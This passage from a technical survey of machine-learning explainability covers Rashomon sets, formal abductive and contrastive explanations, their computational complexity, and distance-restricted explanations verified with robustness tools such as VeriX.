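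The scores also reflect the quality of both the model and the explainer. A low MeGe may mean that the explainer is noisy or that the five models really use different features. *Sparks of Explainability* treats this as useful and presents the measures mainly as a way to find models with better explanations. That works if the developer compares models using the same explainer, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to trust a particular heat map.

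MeGe is still available to researchers. DEEL's *API* documentation for Xplique, a library of explainers and metrics, lists it as a representativity metric but has no instructions for using it yet. Interpreto's *Concepts Dictionary Metrics* makes a related comparison by measuring how similar two concept dictionaries are, which are sets of patterns that an explainer extracts from inside a model.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

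MeGe assumes a good explanation persists across the five models. But if every dog in the training data has both a collar and a tail, as in the objection to ROAR, one model may learn to use the collar and another the tail, and both may be equally accurate. Faithful explanations of the two models should then differ, and MeGe would penalise them for it.

Researchers call a group of models with nearly equal performance a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) uses Fisher, Rudin and Dominici's definition, in which a model belongs to the set if its average error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's.

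Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how much explanations vary between models that make the same predictions. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models on 24 datasets, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. In one example, a model built from decision trees and a linear model both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions for the first model and age for the second.

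Models of the same type agreed much more than models of different types. A linear model's SHAP value for feature j, assuming independent features, is

wⱼ · (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

where wⱼ is the feature's weight. The score for education, for instance, can't depend on a person's experience. A tree-based model can learn that education matters more for people with experience, so its SHAP value for education can depend on both. Thackshanaramana argues that more data won't remove the disagreement when features interact in this way.

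SHAP could still be right about both models despite this disagreement. The comparisons require the models to predict the same class, but SHAP can explain the numerical output behind that prediction, which may differ between models. Differences in architecture were the largest source of disagreement in that study, and the five models in a MeGe test normally have the same architecture.

Chance can still affect these tests, however. Neural networks usually start training from random weights, and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that different starting weights often led to markedly different attributions, even when the models predicted the same class. Fel and colleagues define their procedure for a deterministic training algorithm. If the starting weights vary between folds, a low MeGe may be due to those weights rather than the missing images.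 Retraining several models on the same folds with different starting weights would show how much of the distance comes from chance alone.

Researchers also disagree about whether explanations should agree across a Rashomon set. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) considers linear models that make similar predictions but give two features different relative weights. A metric that compares every explanation with one fixed answer favours the same explanation for all these models, which hides the difference between them. An auditor choosing between such models needs explanations that reveal this difference, while a scientist who wants to learn about a disease rather than the models has more reason to look for features that persist across models.

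*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary model in the set. To address this, it restricts the set during training by fixing in advance which concepts the model can use and how to calculate each concept's contribution. Separate training runs still produce different parameters, but their explanations use the same concepts and the same calculation method.

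## What does an abductive explanation guarantee?

An abductive explanation is a set of features proven to be enough to produce the model's prediction. As long as those features keep their values, the model predicts the same class whatever values the other features take. The set is also subset-minimal, so dropping any feature from it would break the guarantee. Robustness tests don't provide this proof. An attack on the features an explanation treats as irrelevant can refute the explanation but can't confirm it, and an explanation that passes a retraining test may still include too few features to produce the prediction.

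### Explanations from a compiled classifier

In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) computed such explanations for classifiers that combine the evidence from each feature into a probability. Their example classifier decides whether a university admits an applicant, based on four yes/no features: work experience (W), first-time application (F), a pass in the entrance exam (E) and good grades (G). It admits anyone with a probability of at least 0.5. The table covers every possible applicant.

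| What the applicant lacks | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9971 | admit |
| W | 0.6105 | admit |
| F | 0.9732 | admit |
| E | 0.9890 | admit |
| G | 0.5642 | admit |
| F and E | 0.9057 | admit |
| W and F | 0.1438 | reject |
| W and E | 0.2933 | reject |
| W and G | 0.0060 | reject |
| F and G | 0.1218 | reject |
| E and G | 0.2552 | reject |
| Three or four of them | below 0.05 | reject |

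For an applicant who has all four features, work experience and good grades guarantee admission, because even without F and E her probability would be 0.9057. Work experience or good grades alone would not be enough. The sets {W, F, E} and {F, E, G} also guarantee admission, and neither contains an unnecessary feature. Logicians call such minimal sets prime implicants, so Shih and colleagues called them prime-implicant explanations. Later papers mostly call them abductive explanations.

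Checking only the worst case works here because each feature can only raise the probability. Other classifiers need a more general method. Shih and colleagues convert the classifier into an ordered decision diagram, a kind of flowchart described in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003). Each node tests one feature, the tests come in a fixed order, and every path ends in yes or no. The diagram gives the same decision as the classifier on every input but contains no probabilities, and algorithms for finding prime implicants in such diagrams already existed.

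Shih and colleagues tried this on a classifier that predicts a US Congress member's party from 16 votes with 91.0% accuracy. The diagram had 630 nodes. For one Republican, the prediction had 30 different explanations, and the two shortest contained nine votes each. But compiling even a simple Bayesian classifier is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. For n yes/no features, the bound on the diagram's size grows like 2^(n/2).

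### A solver instead of a diagram

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) avoid compilation by writing the trained model as a set of constraints. They then use a solver to check whether a set of feature values entails the predicted class. The solver searches for an input that has the same values for those features but that the model assigns to another class. If no such input exists, those feature values guarantee the prediction. The method works for any model that can be written as constraints the solver can handle.

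The name comes from abduction, which means reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would explain it. Here, the observation is the prediction, and the hypotheses are the input's feature values.

Let κ be the classifier, and let v be an input that it assigns to class c. A set of features X is a weak abductive explanation if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

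A weak abductive explanation is an abductive explanation (AXp) if no smaller subset of its features is also a weak abductive explanation. The set of all features is always a weak abductive explanation, but usually a useless one.

A contrastive explanation describes what could alter the prediction. A set Y is a weak contrastive explanation if

for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c

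It is a contrastive explanation (CXp) if no smaller set inside it satisfies this condition.

The toy classifier from earlier assigns class 1 if 0 < x1 < 2 and 4·x1 ≥ x2 + x3. At the instance (1, 1, 1), Huang and Marques-Silva find that the only abductive explanation contains all three features. If x1 is free, setting it to 3 changes the class. If x2 is free, setting it to 4 makes x2 + x3 equal to 5, which is more than 4·x1, and the same holds for x3. In the adversarial test, fixing x1 was enough to preserve the class under small changes to x2 and x3, but {x1} had an irrelevant-set threshold of only 2, and an abductive explanation needs an infinite threshold.

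### What the guarantee covers

In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) tell a story about two friends who apply to the same bank. The bank's AI rejects Clive because of his age range and income range, and approves Bessie for the same reasons. Two applicants with opposite decisions can't both have the same abductive explanation, because the feature values in it would have to guarantee both approval and rejection.

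An abductive explanation guarantees the predicted class but not the model's confidence. The explanation {W, F, E} guarantees admission, but the probability could fall from 0.9971 to 0.5642. A correct explanation also doesn't show that the model is sensible. If the newsgroup classifier predicts atheism because of the word "Posting", the explanation may well contain "Posting".

The guarantee covers every combination of values for the other features, including combinations that never occur in reality. An explanation for the flu patient might have to include her age only because the model would make a different prediction for a pregnant two-year-old. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list this as an open problem and point to early work that limits the proof to inputs satisfying known constraints.

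### How the two kinds of explanation determine each other

The applicant with all four features has five contrastive explanations: {W, F}, {W, E}, {W, G}, {F, G} and {E, G}. Losing only one feature in a pair wouldn't change the decision, but losing both would. {F, E} isn't a contrastive explanation because an applicant who lacks only those two features still gets in.

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that the abductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The table shows which features each abductive explanation shares with each contrastive one.

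| Abductive explanation | {W, F} | {W, E} | {W, G} | {F, G} | {E, G} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {W, G} | W | W | W, G | G | G |
| {W, F, E} | W, F | W, E | W | F | E |
| {F, E, G} | F | E | G | F, G | E, G |

No cell is empty, because each abductive explanation must share a feature with every contrastive one. If an abductive explanation shared no feature with {W, F}, for instance, both W and F would be free to change, and the applicant could be rejected despite the guarantee. Conversely, if a set contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, fixing those features keeps the prediction the same, because no contrastive explanation has all its features free to change. The proof adapts Raymond Reiter's 1987 result on diagnosing faulty systems.

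A feature therefore belongs to every abductive explanation if changing it alone can alter the prediction. This is true of all three features in the toy classifier, so its only abductive explanation is {x1, x2, x3}.

The duality holds only for contrastive explanations that allow a change to any other class. It doesn't cover targeted questions, such as why the model predicts a 7 and not a 9.

### Finding one explanation by deletion

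The simplest way to find an abductive explanation is the deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature and ask the solver whether the prediction can now change.
3. If it can, fix the feature again. Otherwise, leave it free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature, then return the features that are still fixed.

This takes one solver call per feature. A single pass is enough because freeing more features only gives the prediction more ways to change, so a feature that had to stay fixed early in the pass would still have to stay fixed at the end. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace the algorithm to work on inconsistent constraints from the early 1990s, and note that some researchers see the idea in John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* of 1843.

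The result can depend on the order in which the features are freed. For the admitted applicant, the order W, F, E, G gives {F, E, G}. The first step frees W because the other three features guarantee admission, but all three are needed for that guarantee, so none of them can then be freed. The order F, E, W, G gives {W, G}, and G, W, F, E gives {W, F, E}.

Contrastive explanations are easier to extract than abductive ones. Known algorithms can find a contrastive explanation with a number of solver calls that grows only logarithmically with the number of features, while finding an abductive explanation takes linearly many calls in the worst case.

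### Turning a neural network into constraints

Many neural networks consist of ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output the larger of that sum and zero. A mixed-integer linear programming solver handles linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva use an existing encoding that describes each neuron with three extra variables: its output t, a slack variable s and a switch z that is either 0 or 1.

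- weighted sum = t − s, with t ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- if z = 1, then t ≤ 0
- if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

When z is 1, t must be 0, so the sum is −s and can't be positive. When z is 0, s must be 0 and the output equals the sum. Without the switch, the solver could set t = 1 and s = 1.5 for a sum of −0.5, which satisfies the equation but gives the wrong output.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev work through a network with one neuron and two inputs that can each be 0 or 1. The network predicts class 1 if the weighted sum x1 + x2 − 0.5 is positive, so it predicts class 1 for the input (1, 0). The deletion algorithm first frees x1, letting it vary while x2 stays at 0. The solver finds that x1 = 0 gives a sum of −0.5, which belongs to class 0, so x1 has to stay in the explanation. The algorithm then frees x2 with x1 fixed at 1. The sum is now either 0.5 or 1.5, so the class can't change, and the abductive explanation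 is {x1}.

A larger network needs such constraints for every neuron. Each switch can double the number of combinations, so 20 neurons allow up to about a million. A good solver rules out many at once, but the worst case still grows exponentially.

### Finding the smallest explanation

Deletion guarantees that no feature in the explanation is unnecessary, but a different set of features may form a smaller explanation. The algorithm can't get from {F, E, G} to {W, G} because it never puts back a feature it has freed.

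Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva find the smallest explanation with a second algorithm, based on hitting sets. It collects counterexamples and always tests the smallest set of features that hits all of them. For the admitted applicant, it could go like this:

| Features fixed | Counterexample lacks | Sets to hit so far |
|---|---|---|
| none | W and G | {W, G} |
| W | F and G | {W, G}, {F, G} |
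| G | W and E | {W, G}, {F, G}, {W, E} |
| W and G | none exists | |

The last set is the smallest explanation because any set that guarantees the prediction has to hit every counterexample, and no single feature hits all three. With different counterexamples, the algorithm could need more rounds, and in the worst case the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features.

Each round also requires finding a smallest hitting set, which is NP-hard, though modern solvers can often do it in practice. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that collecting contrastive examples and computing their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching directly for a smallest explanation.

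The solver tests a set of features by establishing that every input with the same values for those features gets the same class. Finding the smallest explanation is harder because the solver has to establish that some set of at most k features passes this test and that no smaller set does.

### How the difficulty depends on the model

Complexity theory makes these differences precise. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-hard and coNP-hard problems probably have no such algorithm. Problems that are complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ are probably harder still, with no such algorithm even on a computer that could answer any NP question instantly.

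*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees, perceptrons (simple linear classifiers) and ReLU networks. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to rule-based models and to groups of models that vote. The results in the table are for yes/no features.

| Model | One AXp | Smallest AXp | Smallest CXp |
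|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Decision set or list | coNP-hard | coNP-hard | NP-hard |
| Majority vote of decision trees | coNP-hard | coNP-hard | NP-hard |
| ReLU network | coNP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

The smallest explanation is easy to find for a perceptron because each feature contributes separately to a sum. It's enough to rank the features by their contribution to the prediction and keep the top ones until the rest can't outweigh them.

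A model that is easy to read can still be hard to explain in this sense. Decision sets and lists consist of if-then rules, but finding even one abductive explanation for them is coNP-hard. Decision trees are easier to explain, but the path from the root to a leaf is often a poor explanation because it contains unnecessary features. According to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, this is often true of more than 80% of the paths in trees from state-of-the-art learning programs.

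These are worst-case results, so they don't predict how long a particular explanation will take. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that solvers explain large random forests efficiently despite the theoretical difficulty. Ordyniak and colleagues show that explaining voting trees is tractable when both the number of trees and their size are small. Neural networks were still hard to explain in practice in 2022, and larger ones need other techniques.

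### Results on small neural networks

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva tested their method on 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features. The networks had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons and an accuracy of at least 92%. On every dataset, the deletion algorithm with the mixed-integer solver took less than a second per explanation on average.

The explanations contained 60.5% of the features on average. Dataset averages ranged from 28.5% for the congressional votes to about 87% for a dataset about types of glass. The explanations for some predictions needed every feature, so they just repeated the original input.

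The hitting-set algorithm, which finds the smallest explanations, finished on only nine of the 12 datasets within the limit of 30 minutes per dataset. Its explanations contained 52.6% of the features on average, compared with about 58% for the deletion algorithm on the same nine datasets. The deletion algorithm's average of 60.5% covers all 12 datasets, so comparing 52.6% with that figure exaggerates the benefit. On one heart-disease dataset, finding the smallest explanation took 5.14 seconds on average, compared with 0.32 seconds for deletion, and reduced the average size only from 8.62 features to 7.89.

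They also trained four networks on the congressional votes and explained the prediction for the same Republican that Shih and colleagues had used. The explanations contained three to five votes, while the shortest ones for the Bayesian classifier had nine. From this, they suggest that neural networks may generalise better. But the two methods explained different models, so the shorter explanations don't show that one method is better. The networks may simply have relied on fewer votes.

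Images were much harder to explain, even though the MNIST networks had only 15 or 20 hidden neurons and only had to distinguish two digits, such as 1 and 3. The deletion algorithm makes a solver call for each of the 784 pixels. It took 52.86 seconds on average, and its explanations contained 63.92% of the pixels, or about 500. The hitting-set algorithm found no smallest explanations within an hour.

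### The order of deletion changes the picture

The MNIST explanations also show how much the order of deletion matters. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva first freed pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right. The algorithm freed the top of the image and kept the bottom, where the remaining pixels were needed to exclude the other digit. They acknowledge that the resulting explanation is logically correct but gives a user little idea of why the network recognised the digit.

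They then tried two other orders. Freeing the pixels furthest from the centre first produced explanations concentrated in the middle. Freeing dark pixels first kept more of the bright ones, which make up the digit. None of the explanations for the 1 followed its shape exactly. A 1 can fit inside a 3, so an explanation for the 1 also needs some dark pixels where a 3 would be bright.

All these explanations are equally valid, and the solver has proved each one. A user who sees only one of them could easily conclude that the network uses only the bottom of the image, or only the centre. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example. A bank approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than $50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has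 three abductive explanations: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. If the bank shows her only the first, she can't tell that her credit score would have been enough by itself.

A lender could also abuse this choice to keep gender out of its explanations, by trying to free gender first. The explanation would then mention gender only if changing the applicant's gender and nothing else could alter the decision.

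### Listing all the explanations

One reply is to compute every explanation, which the duality makes possible. The algorithm proposes a set that hits all the contrastive explanations found so far and uses the solver to check whether the set guarantees the prediction. If it does, the set is a new abductive explanation. If it doesn't, the counterexample leads to a new contrastive explanation. The search ends when no untested candidates remain.

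In the paper that proved the duality, Ignatiev and colleagues did this for every prediction in six datasets. The models were boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. Each model had 50 trees per class. The table gives averages per prediction.

| Dataset | AXps | CXps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 9.4 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| Lending | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 21.1 | 1.0 |
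| Compas (reoffending) | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| German credit | 59.2 | 66.8 | 16.9 |
| Spambase | 8.1 | 10.6 | 2.9 |

The contrastive explanations were more numerous but usually smaller, and many contained just one feature. They could also expose a flaw in the data. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model to distinguish real MNIST digits from computer-generated ones. For one real digit, changing a single edge pixel was enough to alter the prediction. The generator sometimes left grey pixels at the edges, and the model had learned to rely on them.

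An auditor checking whether gender could be part of the reason for a refusal may not need the whole list of abductive explanations. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one, so the auditor can search whichever kind is easier to compute. For decision trees, this is the contrastive kind. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that an algorithm can find all contrastive explanations in polynomial time, which isn't true of abductive ones.

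### Choosing or combining explanations

Few people would read 59 explanations of one credit decision, so another option is to select one according to stated preferences, as the different deletion orders do for images. Biradar and colleagues describe work by Audemard and colleagues that does this. The user then gets a single short explanation but still does not see the alternatives.

Biradar and colleagues instead combine all the abductive explanations into one score per feature. They propose three indices, the first two of which come from the study of voting power:

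- The Holler-Packel index counts the explanations that contain the feature.
- The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but gives an explanation with n features a weight of 1/n.
- The Responsibility index is 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature.

For the applicant with all four features, whose explanations are {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}, the scores are:

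| Index | W | F | E | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Responsibility | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The Holler-Packel index gives the four features equal scores, while the other two indices give higher scores to work experience and grades because those two are sufficient together. Biradar and colleagues prove that each index is the only one with a certain list of desirable properties, but the lists differ, so the user still has to decide which properties matter. All three give a score of zero to any feature that appears in no abductive explanation.

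However, fixing the highest-scoring features doesn't necessarily guarantee the prediction. Suppose a prediction has four abductive explanations: {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, E} and {B, F}. A and B score highest on the first two indices, but fixing only A and B doesn't guarantee the prediction, because {A, B} contains none of the four explanations. Computing the exact scores also requires finding every abductive explanation, which is infeasible for an MNIST digit when finding just one takes nearly a minute.

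## What changes when the guarantee covers only nearby inputs?

An abductive explanation has to hold for every value the other features could take, so it often has to include the whole input, as in the toy classifier. This problem is especially common with text networks, which represent each word as a vector. A solver that can set a vector's numbers to any value can usually change the prediction by altering a single word's vector.

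A distance-restricted explanation guarantees the prediction only for inputs within the perturbation radius of the original. It can be much shorter than an unrestricted explanation, but its guarantee is weaker, and a smaller radius weakens it further.

### Explanations and counterexamples conflict with each other

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) established an early formal link between the two. It starts with absolute explanations, which are not tied to a particular input. An absolute explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a given prediction in every input that contains them. A counterexample is a minimal set that guarantees a different prediction.

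The example is a set of rules for deciding whether to wait to be seated at a restaurant. The rows of the table are the two explanations for "wait", the columns are the three counterexamples, and each cell names a feature on which the explanation and the counterexample conflict.

| | Weekday, restaurant empty or full | Wait over 60 minutes | Restaurant empty or full, top price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some customers, wait up to 60 minutes | customers | wait | customers |
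| Weekend, not top price, wait up to 60 minutes | day | wait | price |

Every explanation conflicts with every counterexample, because otherwise a single evening could match both and the rules would have to give two answers. A year later, the group published the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations, which applies the same idea to a single input.

Distance matters when someone wants an adversarial example for a particular evening. They find the counterexample that the evening can match with the smallest change, and keep all the other features the same. For a weekday with some customers, top prices and a ten-minute wait, the rules predict waiting. If the restaurant fills up, the evening matches the first counterexample and the prediction changes.

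Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrated the duality on a network that distinguishes a handwritten 5 from a 6. They made every pixel black or white and allowed changes only to a 20-pixel patch in an image of a 5. They found 20 explanations of one pixel each, so a single black pixel in the patch guaranteed the prediction "5". A counterexample has to conflict with all 20 explanations, so the only one turned the whole patch white, and the network classified the resulting image as a 6.

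The explanations in this work still cover every possible input, since distance only helps choose among the counterexamples. Huang and Marques-Silva object that the result therefore doesn't readily apply to explanations of a single prediction.

### Replacing words with their neighbours

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, put the limit into the explanation itself. Their explanation of a text is a set of words that guarantees the prediction as long as the vectors of the other words stay within certain regions. They consider two kinds of region:

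- An epsilon-ball contains every vector within a distance epsilon of the word's own vector.
- A nearest-neighbour box is the smallest box that contains the vectors of the k words closest to it.

Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, and "bad" is at (1, 2), with neighbours "poor" at (2, 2) and "awful" at (1, 4). The box around them runs from 1 to 2 in the first number and from 2 to 4 in the second. It also contains points such as (2, 4) that may not correspond to any word, so an explanation may need extra words to protect against inputs that nobody could type. But predictions are easier to verify over boxes than over more exact shapes, and La Malfa and colleagues found k easier to interpret and tune than epsilon.

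Even a guarantee that covers only a small epsilon-ball can require a long explanation. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation at an epsilon of 0.1 contained every word.

The user can also give each word a weight. An optimal robust explanation is a set of words with the lowest total weight among those that guarantee the prediction. If every word has the same weight, it is the shortest explanation.

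An include constraint forces certain words into the explanation. It can be used to repair an explanation from another method, such as an Anchors rule, by adding the fewest words needed for a guarantee. An exclude constraint keeps certain words out and can be used to detect bias. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only protected words, such as a director's name, can alter it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every robust explanation contains at least one protected word.

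The proof also provides a simple test for whether any robust explanation avoids the protected words. Fixing more unprotected words can't break an explanation's guarantee, so it is enough to fix all of them and run a verifier once to check whether the prediction can still change. In two film reviews, every robust explanation had to contain a protected proper name. One result used boxes around 27 neighbours, but the other used 375, and a large enough box can make almost any word look like a source of bias. The test also misses a protected word that matters only when other words change too.

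### Results on reviews and tweets

La Malfa and colleagues explained predictions for 40 texts each from SST and IMDB, which contain film reviews, and from a collection of Twitter posts. The networks classified texts as positive or negative, with accuracies between 69% and 89%. They had at most six layers and about 20,000 parameters, and took inputs of up to 100 words. Each word's vector contained only five numbers, to balance accuracy against ease of verification.

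The hitting-set algorithm from work on abductive explanations was often hard to run to completion. La Malfa and colleagues sped it up with adversarial attacks that change only a few words, because small counterexamples narrow the search quickly. They also used a second algorithm that searches for the set of words with the greatest total weight that can safely be left out. The table shows the time in seconds for three texts at an epsilon of 0.05.

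| Text | Hitting sets | Hitting sets with attacks | Search for words to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 87.66 | 8.67 | 47.56 |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 114.99 | 10.49 | 0.44 |
| "I just seen ur tweetz plz write bak" | over 7,200 | 159.11 | 930.83 |

Neither approach was always faster. A larger radius made the problem much harder. In one comparison, raising the radius (epsilon) from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the average explanation length from 5 to 7.5 words, and the second algorithm's average time rose from 8 seconds to 42 minutes.

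The explanations also helped diagnose errors. One network labelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. The explanation showed that the network had relied on "not" as a negative word and missed the double negation.

Which words count as nearby depends on the word vectors, and La Malfa and colleagues trained theirs on the same sentiment task. Training on that task tends to group words by sentiment, so the neighbours of "dreadful" are probably other negative words. A guarantee is easier to get for such neighbours than for words that fit the sentence equally well, such as "good" in place of "bad".

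### VeriX and its counterfactuals

VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) works like the deletion algorithm, except that each free pixel in an image can change by at most epsilon. If freeing a pixel lets the prediction change, VeriX keeps that pixel in the explanation and saves the altered image that the verifier found.

In an example with nine features, the verifier finds features 1, 2 and 3 irrelevant, but the class can change when feature 4 is also free, so feature 4 goes into the explanation. Checking the remaining features in order adds 5 and 8 and shows that 6, 7 and 9 are irrelevant. The explanation is {4, 5, 8}.

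Each of those three features comes with a counterfactual, a nearby input with a different prediction, without extra computation. But the counterfactual for feature 5 may also change features 1, 2 and 3, so it doesn't prove that changing feature 5 alone could alter the prediction.

Wu and colleagues call VeriX's explanations optimal, meaning only that no feature in the set is unnecessary. Testing the pixels in a different order could produce a smaller explanation. VeriX therefore starts with the pixels that seem least important. To choose the order, it changes one pixel at a time, measures how much the network's confidence falls, and sorts the pixels from least to most sensitive.

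This step has the same baseline problem as a removal test. Setting a black background pixel to zero has no effect, so on MNIST, Wu and colleagues reverse each pixel's brightness instead. A poor choice of replacement value can make the explanation larger but not wrong, because the verifier still checks every pixel.

VeriX was tested on MNIST digits of 784 pixels, with changes of up to 5%, and on traffic signs of 1,024 pixels, with changes of up to 0.5%. The table gives averages per image.

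| Order | MNIST, pixels kept | MNIST, seconds | Signs, pixels kept | Signs, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sensitivity | 180.6 | 174.8 | 357.0 | 853.9 |
| Random | 294.2 | 157.5 | 383.5 | 814.2 |

The sensitivity order shortened the MNIST explanations by 39%, but the traffic-sign explanations by only 7%. The traffic-sign explanations mostly stayed within the sign, while the MNIST explanations also included scattered background pixels that would have suggested another digit if they were white. The counterfactuals showed which digit each pixel helped to rule out, such as 8, 5 or 2 when the image was a 1.

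### Keeping an aircraft on the taxiway

Wu and colleagues also explained a network that estimates how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway. The network takes a 27 by 54 pixel greyscale image from a camera on the right wing. Its output is a distance rather than a class, so VeriX guarantees that the estimate stays within a chosen tolerance.

The explanations included the centreline and a more distant line, as expected. In some images they also included an unmarked area at the bottom, perhaps because the network's prediction depends on there being no line there.

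The guarantee allows brightness changes of up to 5%, but only in pixels outside the explanation. Wu and colleagues suggest that this could let aircraft keep taxiing safely through modest changes in brightness, such as those due to weather, but a change in the weather would alter the pixels in the explanation too. The guarantee also limits only how much the estimate can change, and the original estimate may already be wrong. In one image, the network estimated 1.55 metres when the true distance was 1.75.

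### Explanations from any complete robustness tool

Huang and Marques-Silva generalised these definitions to any lp norm. For a classifier κ and an input v of class c, a set of features X is a weak distance-restricted abductive explanation if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, and ‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε, then κ(x) = c

As before, a weak distance-restricted abductive explanation is a full one if no smaller subset of its features is also a weak one. A set Y is a weak distance-restricted contrastive explanation if changing only the features in Y, by at most ε in total, can alter the class. Each abductive explanation is still a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa, as long as both kinds use the same norm and radius. Unrestricted explanations are the special case where the norm is l0 and the radius equals the number of features. More recent work on neural networks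 often assumes a distance limit from the start. *FAME* (2026), for example, uses "abductive explanation" for the distance-restricted kind.

The norm sets one distance limit for the whole input, whereas La Malfa and colleagues give each word its own region. The two approaches are equivalent under l-infinity, because that norm limits each number separately. Under l2, moving one word leaves less distance for the others, so a guarantee with a single limit is weaker.

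The definition turns explanation into a series of robustness questions. The deletion algorithm needs to know only whether an adversarial example exists when certain features are fixed. Huang and Marques-Silva show that any robustness tool can answer if it has three properties:

- It lets the user fix features at their original values.
- It is sound, so every adversarial example it reports is real.
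- It is complete, so it always reports one if any exists.

A tool with these properties can explain a model without the new logical encoding that earlier formal methods needed for each type of model. The simpler algorithm queries the tool once per feature, so the time needed for an explanation depends on the tool's speed. Huang and Marques-Silva also adapt QuickXplain, an algorithm that tests features in blocks and needs fewer queries when the final explanation is small. They used the simpler algorithm for their experiments on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have only five input features.

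### What a timeout costs

Complete tools can take too long on a large network. If the tool runs out of time while checking a feature, the deletion algorithm has to keep that feature because an adversarial example might exist. The final set still guarantees the prediction, but may contain unnecessary features.

In the toy classifier, {x1} is an explanation at an l1 radius of 1. If the tool times out when the algorithm frees x2, the algorithm keeps x2 and returns {x1, x2}, which is a correct explanation but not a minimal one.

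Wu and colleagues replaced their complete verifier with a faster one that sometimes returns "unknown". On MNIST, the average explanation grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. On the traffic signs, the average explanation grew only from 357.0 to 385.2 pixels, and the time hardly changed. The faster verifier could resolve most queries about the signs because the radius was a tenth of the one used for MNIST.

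An adversarial attack can't replace the verifier here, because if it missed an adversarial example, the algorithm would free a feature that must stay fixed for the guarantee to hold. An attack is enough to find a weak contrastive explanation, however, because a single successful attack proves that changing the features it changed can alter the prediction.

### How Robustness-S decides the question

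The definition above and Robustness-S, the smallest prediction-changing alteration confined to a set of features, describe the same thing from opposite sides. Suppose X isn't a weak explanation at radius ε. Then some input x has the same values as v on X, lies within ε of v, and belongs to another class. Let δ = x − v. This change is zero on X, has a size of at most ε, and alters the prediction. Conversely, any such δ shows that X fails. Therefore

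X is a weak distance-restricted explanation at radius ε exactly when Robustness-S > ε, where S contains every feature outside X

If no change to S alters the prediction, Robustness-S is infinite and X works at every radius. If the boundary belongs to the original class, as it does in the toy classifier for falls in x1 and rises in x2 or x3, X also works when ε equals the threshold.

The table shows this applied to the toy classifier at the input (1, 1, 1). The classifier predicts class 1 if 0 < x1 < 2 and 4·x1 ≥ x2 + x3.

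| Features fixed | Features free to change | Robustness-S of the free features (l1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | x1, x2, x3 | 0.5 |
| x1 | x2, x3 | 2 |
| x2 | x1, x3 | 0.5 |
| x3 | x1, x2 | 0.5 |
| x2, x3 | x1 | 0.5 |
| x1, x2 | x3 | 2 |
| x1, x3 | x2 | 2 |
| x1, x2, x3 | none | infinite |

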